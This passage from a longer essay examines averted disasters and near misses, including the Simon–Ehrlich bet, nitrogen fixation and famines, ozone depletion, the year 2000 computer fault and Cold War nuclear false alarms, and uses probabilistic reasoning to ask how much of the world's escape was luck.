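After his win, Simon pressed for another bet. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered him 15 bets on trends between 1994 and 2004, such as rising carbon dioxide, higher temperatures and the loss of species. Simon turned them all down. The economist Bryan Caplan recounts in *Truth Serum* that Simon compared himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics and is offered a bet on the condition of the track instead.

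Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) calculated in *Care to Wager Again?* that, over the proposed decade, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. When they extended the comparison to the latest data they had, the score was nine to three. They also found that the measures of human welfare Simon preferred went his way, except that skin cancer became slightly more common. World life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018, and people had more food and more fish to eat.

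Desrochers and colleagues think this largely vindicates Simon. It does show that people's lives can improve while many environmental conditions get worse. But a family can spend more each year while using up its savings, and its spending would look healthy until the money ran out. Life expectancy is a weak warning sign for the same reason, since it measures how people are living now and not what they are using up.

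Ehrlich came to accept part of Simon's case. His friend James Salzman, an environmental lawyer, wrote Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) after Ehrlich died in March 2026. Salzman recalls Ehrlich admitting that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how markets bring down commodity prices. But Salzman argues that the bet tested only things people buy and sell, whereas clean air and a stable climate have no market price.

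### Food, and the famines that came anyway

Food does have a price, but that price can rise beyond what the people who most need food can afford, so the history of food is a harder test than the history of metals.

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the wheat-eating countries were running out of new land to plough and would face a wheat shortage by the 1930s. To harvest more from each field, farmers needed nitrogen in a form that plants could use. The main source was sodium nitrate from the deserts of Chile, and those deposits were limited. Nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, but its atoms are bound in pairs too tightly for wheat to use. Crookes called capturing this nitrogen a discovery "awaiting the ingenuity of chemists".

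The German chemist Fritz Haber succeeded in 1909 by combining nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction gives off heat, so a cool mixture would eventually produce the most ammonia, but far too slowly. Haber heated the gases and used a catalyst to speed up the reaction. He also put them under great pressure, which favours ammonia because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, then had to make the process work in a factory. His colleagues ran thousands of trials to find a cheap catalyst, and he redesigned the steel reactors, which burst because hydrogen weakened the metal. The first plant opened in 1913. By common estimates, nitrogen from the Haber–Bosch process now helps grow the food of about half the world's people.

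Crookes had therefore identified a real limit, and chemists overcame it well before his deadline. He had also said what kind of solution to look for, and other inventors were already trying different methods, so the success owed far more to skill than to luck. After the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate during the First World War, German factories used the same chemistry to make explosives from ammonia, which probably helped to prolong the war.

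Seventy years after Crookes, Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. But plant breeders had already done much of the work that would prove him wrong. Norman Borlaug, an American who had worked in Mexico since 1944, had bred short, sturdy wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, with the help of fertiliser, irrigation and guaranteed prices. The change spread to other crops and countries and became known as the Green Revolution.

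Tens of millions of people still starved to death in the half-century after the Haber–Bosch process came into use. The worst famine, in China from 1959 to 1961, killed perhaps 30 million. The government had forced farmers into communes and then seized their grain based on invented harvest figures. In Bengal in 1943, two to three million people died, although the economist Amartya Sen calculated that the food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. Wartime inflation had made rice too expensive for rural labourers.

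People in these places died even though others knew how to grow enough food. Deutsch could reply that knowing how to run a country is also knowledge, and that the Chinese government lacked it. That seems right, but it makes his optimism less reassuring, because chemists solved their problem in fifteen years, while governments kept causing famines for decades afterwards. Lists of averted disasters usually include food because humanity as a whole never ran out, but a survivor of the Chinese famine might not include it.

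### How chemists found the danger to the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, above the weather, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The gases that damaged this layer, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), were themselves a product of ingenuity. Chemists introduced them around 1930 to replace refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire.

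CFCs are so stable that they hardly break down in the lower atmosphere. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, a history of these chemicals, recounts that James Lovelock and his colleagues found in 1973 that nearly all of the two main CFCs ever produced was still in the air. They thought this presented "no conceivable hazard". A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases would eventually go. They would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms. These atoms would then destroy ozone in two steps:

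Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone.

Scientists were ready to check this partly by luck. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, recounts the history in *Paul J. Crutzen*, an interview with Astrid Gräslund (2000). He had trained to build bridges, and entered the field by answering a meteorology department's advertisement for a computer programmer. Only a handful of people then studied the ozone layer. Around 1970, he and the American chemist Harold Johnston separately realised that nitrogen oxides from planned fleets of supersonic airliners could destroy ozone. The public argument over the aircraft brought in research money, so the field already had scientists and models when the CFC problem appeared. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel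 Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls sending Crutzen the first paper before publication and receiving an invitation to lecture in Stockholm.

The United States banned CFCs from spray cans in 1978. In 1982 its National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued production at the 1977 rate would eventually destroy 5 to 7 per cent of the world's ozone. Public interest faded, and manufacturers went on using CFCs in refrigerators and foam.

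In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Crutzen (2001), in *Emission to kill*, called it "a total surprise". The models had missed reactions on ice particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in compounds that do not destroy ozone. When the stratosphere cools below about −80 °C in the Antarctic winter, ice particles form, and reactions on their surfaces turn these compounds into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns. The speed of the destruction also depends on the square of the chlorine concentration. Crutzen told Gräslund that human activity had raised chlorine to about six times its natural level, which made the destruction about 36 times as fast.

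The damage to the ozone layer built up slowly, and for most of that time nobody could see it. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) used climate models to estimate when scientists could have detected it with today's satellites, had these been running since 1950. They found that the loss would have been detectable in 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. The main cause at first was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent already in wide use by the 1930s. Measurements of the total ozone overhead would not have revealed the loss, because natural variation in that total was at least twice as large in the 1950s. Modern instruments could have detected the loss in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica in 1976, nine years before anyone reported it.

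Governments acted quickly once they knew about the hole. In 1987, before scientists had fully worked out its cause, they signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of CFCs. Industrial countries had stopped making CFCs by 1996. NASA Earth Observatory describes how researchers used a computer model to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. They let emissions keep growing by 3 per cent a year, the rate before regulation. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* reports that they found very large losses of ozone by 2065. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* cites other estimates that ultraviolet levels at some latitudes would have more than doubled by the middle of this century.

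The repair is slow and incomplete. Nobody can remove the CFCs already in the air, so the Antarctic ozone hole will probably keep returning until at least the middle of the century. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, warn that unexpected new emissions of banned gases are undermining the treaty.

### If the industry had used bromine

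Crutzen thought the world had come much closer to disaster than the treaty's success suggests. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), he asked what would have happened if the chemical industry had made its products with bromine instead of chlorine. Atom for atom, bromine is almost 100 times as dangerous to ozone.

The reason is that bromine's compounds are less stable than chlorine's. Chlorine spends most of its time in stable compounds, and it takes ice to release it in large amounts. Sunlight and other reactions soon break bromine's compounds apart, so much of it remains free to attack ozone at any temperature. In Crutzen's scenario, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. Before 1974, nobody had thought about what either element would do to the stratosphere. *Obituary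 for Paul J. Crutzen* (Rockström, 2021) quotes him as saying, "I can only conclude that mankind has been extremely lucky."

It is hard to say how lucky the world was. Rockström reports Crutzen's view that the industry might just as well have chosen bromine. But bromine is much rarer than chlorine and costs more, so manufacturers had a reason unrelated to ozone to prefer chlorine. Chemical companies did make bromine compounds called halons for fire extinguishers, and the treaty restricted those too. Perhaps widespread use of bromine refrigerants was always fairly unlikely. Even so, nobody made it less likely by taking care, because nobody knew of the danger then.

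The escape therefore combined skill and luck. Scientists predicted the danger from chemistry and found the cause of the hole within a few years, and governments agreed on a treaty. It was lucky that chlorine acts slowly enough for all this to happen in time, and that the first severe damage appeared over a continent with almost no inhabitants. Simon's mechanism played little part, because no price rises when ozone becomes scarce. Companies did develop substitutes, but they had a much stronger reason to sell them once governments had restricted the original products.

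### The computers that kept working

The danger from computers in the year 2000 was easier to understand. To save memory, early programmers had recorded years with two digits, so many programs would treat 2000 as 1900. Some would miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates, and others might stop working. Few people had expected such programs to last until 2000, but many were still running in banks and government offices.

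Programmers had early warning of the date problem because, by the mid-1990s, some shop tills were crashing when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000. They could also test for faults by setting the clock forward on a copy of a system. They spent years finding and repairing the faults, at a cost of about $100 billion by one common estimate. Almost nothing went wrong when 2000 arrived.

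A quiet New Year was almost certain whether the danger was serious and the repairs worked or the danger had been trivial all along. The likelihood ratio between these explanations is therefore close to 1, and the quiet night by itself favours neither. Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), compares the programmers who took credit for it to a man who sells elephant repellent and cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works.

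Pinker has better evidence than the joke. Many countries and small businesses made few preparations and had no serious problems either. These are the right cases to examine because they show what happens without the repairs. But the comparison is imperfect, because the places that prepared least often depended less on old computers, and some ran software that its makers had already repaired elsewhere. The repairs also missed some faults. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong screening results for Down's syndrome.

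The year 2000 computer date fault was probably real and worth repairing, especially in old programs that handled money and records. But some people had forecast that aircraft would crash and nuclear power stations would melt down. If those forecasts had been sound, the least prepared countries should have had at least a few such disasters, and they had none.

### Failed prophecies and heeded warnings

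Many people conclude from such episodes that predictions of doom deserve little trust. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 essay in Palladium, makes this argument in detail. It traces popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation back to the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. The Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation and the exhaustion of resources, and people now fear artificial intelligence.

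Landau-Taylor finds a similar pattern each time. Serious thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Popular writers drop the qualifications and announce that it will do so within a decade or two. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument. Pinker adds that such warnings find an audience partly because people who spread fear can seem responsible while calmer people seem complacent.

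If alarming stories spread because people want to hear them, the popularity of a new one is poor evidence that it is true. That part of the argument is sound, but it justifies ignoring only a warning's popularity, not the reasoning behind it. Landau-Taylor largely agrees. He accepts that industrial technology might destroy civilisation one day, and that we are surely closer to that than people were in 1918. He recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits.

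Many warnings are also conditional. Baldwin said that war would wipe out civilisation if it came, and he was wrong, because war came and civilisation survived. Ehrlich was wrong too, since he expected mass starvation whatever governments did. Crookes expected a shortage only if chemists failed to capture nitrogen from the air, and Molina and Rowland expected ozone loss if people kept releasing CFCs. Events did not refute these two warnings, because people changed what they were doing. Events have not refuted the claim that a large nuclear war would end civilisation either, because no such war has happened, so Landau-Taylor has to rely on studies of fallout and smoke to argue against it.

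A warning can look false afterwards because people acted on it. Landau-Taylor's own list includes some examples. He writes that the normal operation of industry was able to solve pollution, and mentions the replacement of CFCs, but also notes that most wealthy countries made the clean-up compulsory in the 1970s. Those laws were partly a response to the warnings he is criticising.

Defenders of failed predictions can misuse this reply, since they can claim that someone prevented almost any disaster that didn't happen. They need to show that people did enough in time, and did it at least partly because of the warning. *The Population Bomb* does badly on that test. Borlaug had begun his work in Mexico 24 years before the book appeared, and Indian farmers were already planting his wheat. The ozone warning does much better, because chemists measured the chlorine and identified the reactions, and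 ozone in the upper stratosphere began to recover after emissions fell.

Averting a disaster also makes the next warning harder to believe. Someone who remembers only that computers kept working in 2000 may see less reason to pay for repairs next time, even if the earlier repairs prevented the failures.

### If the first failure had been final

These histories are good evidence that chemists can solve a problem well before the deadline, and that governments can agree to give up a profitable product before every scientific question is settled. People would also need these abilities against an irreversible danger. But lists of averted disasters leave out the ones that people did not avert, such as the harm from leaded petrol. Thomas Midgley, the American engineer who led the development of CFCs, had earlier helped to introduce this fuel. Doctors warned in the 1920s that it would poison people,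 but some drivers kept using it until 2021.

We can apply the record to irreversible dangers more fairly by asking how each case would have ended if the first serious failure had been final. Metals would still count as a success, since prices never rose enough to threaten civilisation. So would the computer fault, whose early failures were small and local. Food would not, because governments learned to prevent famines only after many had happened. Ozone is the most worrying case, because experts correctly predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone but missed the process that did the worst damage, and learned of it only from the ozone hole. If the first severe loss had been worldwide and permanent, the treaty would have come too late.

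An optimist can answer that people take more care when they know that a failure would be final. Before testing an atomic bomb, physicists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Crutzen and Johnston identified the danger from supersonic airliners before airlines had bought them in large numbers. There had been plans for hundreds or even thousands of these aircraft, but by 2000 fewer than ten were flying. High costs and noise also helped to limit their number, so the scientists deserve only part of the credit. Still, cases in which people recognised a danger before it did any serious harm are the most relevant evidence about whether they would avert an irreversible one. These cases are also easy to overlook because no disaster followed.

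## Nuclear close calls and the part played by luck

The 81 years without nuclear war include some close calls, most famously in 1962, when the superpowers nearly fought over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by chance. If there have been many nuclear near misses, luck explains much of why no nuclear war has happened. But some incidents that look frightening afterwards were never likely to start a war, and identifying the real near misses requires examining what stopped each incident.

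### The submarine B-59

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships blockaded Cuba and hunted for Soviet submarines. They dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant to make a submarine surface. The Americans had told Moscow they would do this, but nobody passed the message on to the submarines. The Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London institute Chatham House, describes what happened on one of the submarines, B-59.

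When the charges exploded around B-59, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the general staff and thought war might already have begun. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, remembered him saying, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Vasili Arkhipov, another captain on the submarine, persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders from Moscow, and B-59 surfaced.

Accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing. In the most dramatic one, Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019), three officers had agreed to fire only if all of them voted for it, and only Arkhipov voted no. Lewis and colleagues also report that three officers had to agree, but add that the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, may have helped to calm the captain. That is hard to reconcile with Arkhipov being the only one who voted against firing.

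*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) contrasts two more versions. According to Alexander Mozgovoi, who published Orlov's recollections in 2002, Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and Arkhipov may have narrowly prevented a launch. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya concluded that Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but that the submarine was never close to launching. The sources also differ on the weapons, with Lewis and colleagues giving each submarine three nuclear torpedoes and Baum and colleagues mentioning only one.

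Even an order to ready the torpedo would not settle the question. The captain of another submarine, B-130, gave such an order mainly because he feared his political officer would report him for hesitating.

Soviet commanders had orders to use the nuclear torpedoes if depth charges broke the hull, if they came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow told them to. None of this had happened to B-59, so Arkhipov was probably holding the captain to his instructions rather than defying them. On B-59 three officers had to agree before firing, and this safeguard also seems to have worked. On the other three submarines two officers were enough, and all four crews could fire without asking Moscow. Even if Savranskaya is right, the main protection was the composure of exhausted men who believed they were under attack.

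### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering someone else's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system signalled that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov's instructions were to report an attack at once, because Soviet leaders would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

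Petrov doubted the warning because Soviet planners expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and because the system could not make out any missile trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited another 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that sunlight reflected from American territory had triggered the satellite's warning.

Arms Control Wonk gives a different account, in which Petrov chose not to notify his superiors at all. The difference matters because superiors who knew about the alarm could have overruled him.

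It is unclear whether Soviet leaders would have started a war if Petrov had reported an attack. Lewis and colleagues accept that someone above him might also have concluded that the alarm was false. Other false alarms provide some evidence of how senior officials would have responded, because those alarms went further up the chain of command.

- In November 1962, Soviet agents used a captured spy's secret telephone signal for an imminent Soviet attack. His British handler guessed that the spy was under arrest and told nobody. His American handler did pass the warning on, and his superiors made further checks instead of preparing for war.
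- In November 1979, someone left an exercise tape in the American missile warning system, which then reported a Soviet attack. A separate radar network showed that there was none.
- In June 1980, a general telephoned the American national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 220 Soviet missiles on their way, and then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telling President Carter when a third call informed him that no other system had detected them. A computer chip had failed.

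People further up the American chain of command caught the false alarms that got past the first person, which makes it less likely that Petrov alone prevented a war. But the comparison is imperfect, because Soviet leaders in 1983 were unusually afraid of a surprise attack and had spies looking for signs of one. Earlier that month, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. A report of five missiles might have seemed more believable in Moscow than a report of 2,200 did in Washington.

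Valery Yarynich, a Soviet general who had worked on nuclear command, said that false alarms were frequent. These alarms gave the system more chances to go wrong, but also gave Soviet officers good reason to distrust their satellites.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It was much larger than the rockets they had used before, and its first stage came from an old American missile. To Russian radar operators, it looked very much like a Trident, a nuclear missile that American submarines carry.

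Russian officers could imagine why an attack might begin with only one missile. A nuclear explosion high above the country could have disabled their radars with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack. Within minutes, President Boris Yeltsin had one of the three briefcases through which Russia's leaders could authorise a nuclear launch. He talked by telephone with the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, while they followed the rocket's path. After several minutes, it was clear that the rocket would land outside Russia.

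Norway had written to Russia and other neighbours a month earlier. Kolesnikov complained that the letter gave no precise launch time. Lewis and colleagues reply that it gave the launch site, the landing zone and the dates. Those dates covered nearly four weeks, so both statements can be true. The letter probably never reached the radar station. An American senator later described several minutes of "wild confusion" in Moscow, but the Russian arms control expert Nikolai Sokov thought the warning system had worked properly and had simply misidentified the type of rocket.

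In 1995, the alarm over a rocket went all the way to President Yeltsin, who waited for better information. Nobody had to break a rule to prevent a war. Luck still played some part, because the rocket's path became clear within the time available. Relations between Russia and the West were also fairly good, and Yeltsin had little other reason to expect an attack.

### How incidents get onto the list

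Lewis and colleagues examined 13 cases between 1962 and 2002. They looked for occasions when leaders or officers contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves, as well as the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought deliberate manoeuvring by both sides had driven that crisis.

Five of the cases are attributed at least partly to the escalation of a conflict. Three more began with a technical fault or a mistake in operating a warning system. The other causes were a message that never arrived, a spy's signal, a military exercise that looked like preparation for war, a coup, and the Norwegian rocket.

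The cases vary greatly in how close they came to nuclear war. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Israel's defence minister reportedly asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. If that is the whole story, the government kept control of its weapons. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. A former chief historian of the CIA credited a double agent's warnings with preventing the situation from escalating, but a Soviet general who was working at the general staff at the time said that nobody there had expected an attack.

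Lewis and colleagues chose their cases to study human judgement, so we can't tell from their list how often judgement was needed. An alarm that a technician dismissed within seconds would probably not have left a record, let alone made the list. The researchers warn that they may have found every serious incident or only a small fraction of them.

### What would make an escape lucky

*The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) links luck to the limits of prediction and control. On this view, an escape is lucky to the extent that something other than the practices meant to control nuclear weapons caused it. The escape is lucky if a bomb fails to explode because of an unrelated wiring fault, but not if it fails to explode because its safety switch holds.

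Pelopidas argues that people are overconfident about managing nuclear crises because they have failed to learn from earlier ones. He takes France as a particularly clear case and uses French records to trace how interpretations of the Cuban missile crisis changed there. He also challenges the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into being careful. If fear is not automatic, a leader who has never felt it may think a crisis is more controllable than it is.

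Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, goes further and treats luck as whatever lies beyond risk management, something nobody can calculate. He criticises writers who turn luck into a probability. But an uncontrollable event can still have a probability, as a coin toss does. If nobody could say anything about how probable the escapes were, they would not be evidence of danger either, and the claim that the world has been lucky would be much weaker.

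### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories about dangerous technologies. In one of them, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, which he called "normal accidents", however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

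Other researchers had studied organisations with very good safety records, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. They concluded that an organisation can be highly reliable if its leaders put safety first, provide backups, train people to make good decisions on the spot, and learn from mistakes. Sagan grouped Wildavsky, who had faith in trial and error, with these researchers.

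American nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory because the reliability theorists should have found them easy to explain. The forces had strict discipline and plenty of money, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or started an accidental war. But Sagan found many more dangerous incidents than he had expected, and concluded that Perrow's theory was the better explanation.

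On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane collecting air samples near the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace, partly because the northern lights had made it hard for the pilot to navigate by the stars. Soviet fighters chased it. The Americans sent two fighters from Alaska to escort it home. Because of the crisis, these carried nuclear missiles instead of ordinary ones, and a pilot could have fired one by himself. Nobody had planned for a lost spy plane, a high alert and nuclear-armed escorts to coincide. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken the U-2 for a bomber.

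The alert was a precaution, and so was the 1979 exercise tape, which was meant to train people for a real attack. Measures that protect against one danger can create another. After the 1979 alarm, the American warning command changed its rules on what evidence it needed, but the chip failed less than seven months later. The change dealt with only one source of error, much as software still has rare faults after programmers remove the most common ones.

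Accidents with the weapons are harder to interpret. In 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Arms Control Wonk, five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed. In 1980, a workman at a missile silo in Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded and threw out its nine-megaton warhead, which did not detonate. Engineers fit several safety devices because they expect some to fail, so Damascus can fairly be read as a case of the design working. But the failure of five devices out of six at Goldsboro means the designers had probably misjudged how independent the devices were.

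Neither theory makes a definite prediction about the number of wars in 81 years. Perrow expected an accident eventually, so a long peace doesn't refute him, and a reliability theorist can count every averted disaster as a success. The incidents are better evidence against the narrower claim that the people in charge understood their own systems well enough to know they were safe.

### The case that the calls were not close

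*“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. Tertrais rated them from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and judged that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been responsible and careful, which would mean that prudence rather than luck kept the peace.

The political scientist John Mueller has argued since the 1980s that leaders who remembered the Second World War did not want another, and would probably have avoided one even without nuclear weapons. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, makes the more common argument that nuclear war is unlikely because everyone expects it to be so terrible. Both arguments give a reason to expect prudence during a false alarm, since the people who received it would badly want it to be false.

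Lewis and colleagues agree with Tertrais that cautious people kept many of the incidents from escalating, but they disagree about whether anyone can count on such people being there. Petrov's caution was a reliable safeguard if nearly any officer in his position would have doubted the satellite warning. But if one officer in three would have reported an attack, it was lucky that Petrov was on duty, though his superiors might still have caught the mistake. The incident can't settle this because it shows how only one officer responded.

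The wider set of alarms gives the optimists some support. The people who chose caution differed in nationality, rank and training, and faced different kinds of false evidence, as one would expect if caution were common. But by Laplace's rule of succession, even ten cautious decisions out of ten would leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next person would decide differently. And if Mozgovoi is right about Savitsky, not everyone in these incidents was cautious.

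The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, an essay that criticises nuclear alarmism, points out that historians still disagree about what caused the First World War, after generations of work on millions of documents. Explaining why a war never happened is harder still. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure whether or not the world was lucky.

### Whether the danger of accidents has fallen

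There are good reasons to think that accidental nuclear war has become less likely since the Cold War. Russia and the United States dismantled most of their weapons, so there are fewer that could be accidentally dropped or lost. The number of warheads worldwide fell by two-thirds between 1986 and 2013. Warning systems have probably improved, and no false alarm since 1995 is publicly known to have escalated as far as the one caused by the Norwegian rocket that year.

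Cutting arsenals does less, however, to prevent a false alarm from starting a war. In 2012, Russia and the United States each still had about 900 warheads that they could launch within minutes or hours, and a leader who mistook a false alarm for an attack would need only a few of them to start one.

The 13 cases of Lewis and colleagues also suggest that the kind of danger changed, but they don't show that it clearly became less frequent. Ten happened between 1945 and 1991, four of them within a few weeks in the autumn of 1962. Without those four, there were six cases in 46 years, then three in the 22 or so years before the study appeared, which is almost the same rate. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion about the rate. The last two cases, however, were crises between India and Pakistan rather than technical false alarms.

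Because of secrecy, there may have been more close calls in recent decades than the record shows. The B-59 torpedo incident became public after forty years, and the West learned only in 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Conn (2016), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, warns that a well-known timeline of close calls is probably very incomplete because it relies on incidents that the United States has declassified. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea, and they caution against blaming the United States and Britain for revealing more.

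Some incidents don't stay secret for long, though. Kolesnikov discussed the Norwegian rocket with reporters on the day of the launch, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm within five days. So thirty years without another publicly known alarm at that level is some evidence of improvement, but it would be stronger evidence if governments always disclosed such events.

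Hidden incidents don't necessarily make the world more dangerous than it seems. If there were ten times as many nuclear alarms as we know of, then ten times as many also ended without nuclear war. Discovering more alarms should therefore raise our estimate of how often they occur and lower our estimate of how often they lead to war.

### A coin that teeters on its edge

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, uses a coin toss to explain why close calls contain information that a count of peaceful years leaves out. Each year of the nuclear age is like a toss in which tails means peace and heads means nuclear war. So far every toss has come up tails. But if in some years the coin teetered on its edge before it fell, someone who saw that would be less confident about the next toss than someone who knew only the results.

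The supersonic airliner Concorde shows the value of looking at partial failures. It had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre burst on debris, ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire, and the aircraft crashed. Because Concordes had made so few flights, this one accident took them from the statistically safest airliner to the most dangerous. But their tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of these failures had pierced a fuel tank. An engineer who counted burst tyres as well as crashes could have seen that two of the four steps to a crash, a burst tyre and a ruptured tank, were happening repeatedly.

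The same method breaks the chance of nuclear war into parts:

yearly rate of war = yearly rate of serious alarms × chance that a serious alarm leads to war

Nuclear alarms have happened often enough for people to estimate how frequently they occur, but nobody can directly measure the chance that an alarm will lead to war, because none has yet done so.

Suppose there have been ten serious alarms. If each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent. Avoiding war all ten times was therefore only 2.6 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should now be 72 per cent confident in the lower one, and should still put the chance of war over the next ten alarms at 25 per cent.

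A longer list of alarms makes peace much more informative.

| Chance that each alarm leads to war | Chance of peace after 10 alarms | Chance of peace after 60 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% |
| 1% | 90% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

A long list of close calls is poor proof of extraordinary luck. Sixty alarms without nuclear war are about 300 times as likely if each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war as if each had a 10 per cent chance. Either most of the incidents were not very close, or the list has to be short. But 60 peaceful outcomes barely help to distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance, and a low average can conceal one or two very dangerous incidents.

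We can learn little more about the risk of nuclear war from the number of alarms alone than from the number of years without a war. The details of a near miss are more informative, such as how many safeguards failed and whether the one that held was likely to hold again. Assessing those details requires judgement, which makes the resulting estimates shaky.

Hellman thinks a 25 per cent chance that B-59 would have used its torpedo is not unreasonable, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. Two men are a very small sample, and the estimate depends on Savitsky having been serious. Someone who thought Savranskaya's account just as likely to be true as Mozgovoi's might halve it. The chance of nuclear war also depends on how the Americans would have responded to the torpedo, which nobody knows.

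He identifies another way the same crisis could have led to nuclear war, this time without an accident. Early on, Kennedy and most of his advisers favoured air strikes on Cuba followed by an invasion, and gave little thought to whether nuclear weapons there might be used to repel it. Kennedy's staff prepared a speech announcing that the air strikes had taken place. But Kennedy persuaded newspapers to keep the crisis quiet for a week, and in that time he changed his mind. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later said that an invasion force would almost surely have been attacked with nuclear weapons. Kennedy showed good judgement in using the week to think, but he was also lucky to have it.

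### Models built from alarms

Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1 per cent a year. He dates the nuclear age from 1955, when both superpowers had large arsenals, and thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the risk over the following 66 years. That month would then have been at least eighty times as dangerous as an average one.

Kennedy's own estimate was far higher. He put the chance of war between one in three and even, which *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) suggests may have been too pessimistic. At 1 per cent a year, the risks over the 66 years add up to 0.66, and odds like Kennedy's for the one crisis would account for most or all of that. If he was right, either the rest of the period was very safe or the total risk was well above Hellman's figure. He may also have meant any war with the Soviet Union, not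 necessarily a nuclear one.

In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a more detailed model of the risk that American or Russian leaders might mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch missiles in response. In the model, false alarms occur at random at some average rate, and each has some chance of getting past the officers who check it and causing a leader to launch. The model also accounts for crises, when a leader who already expects an attack is more likely to believe a warning. It uses public information on past alarms, but the chance that a leader would launch still has to be estimated by judgement.

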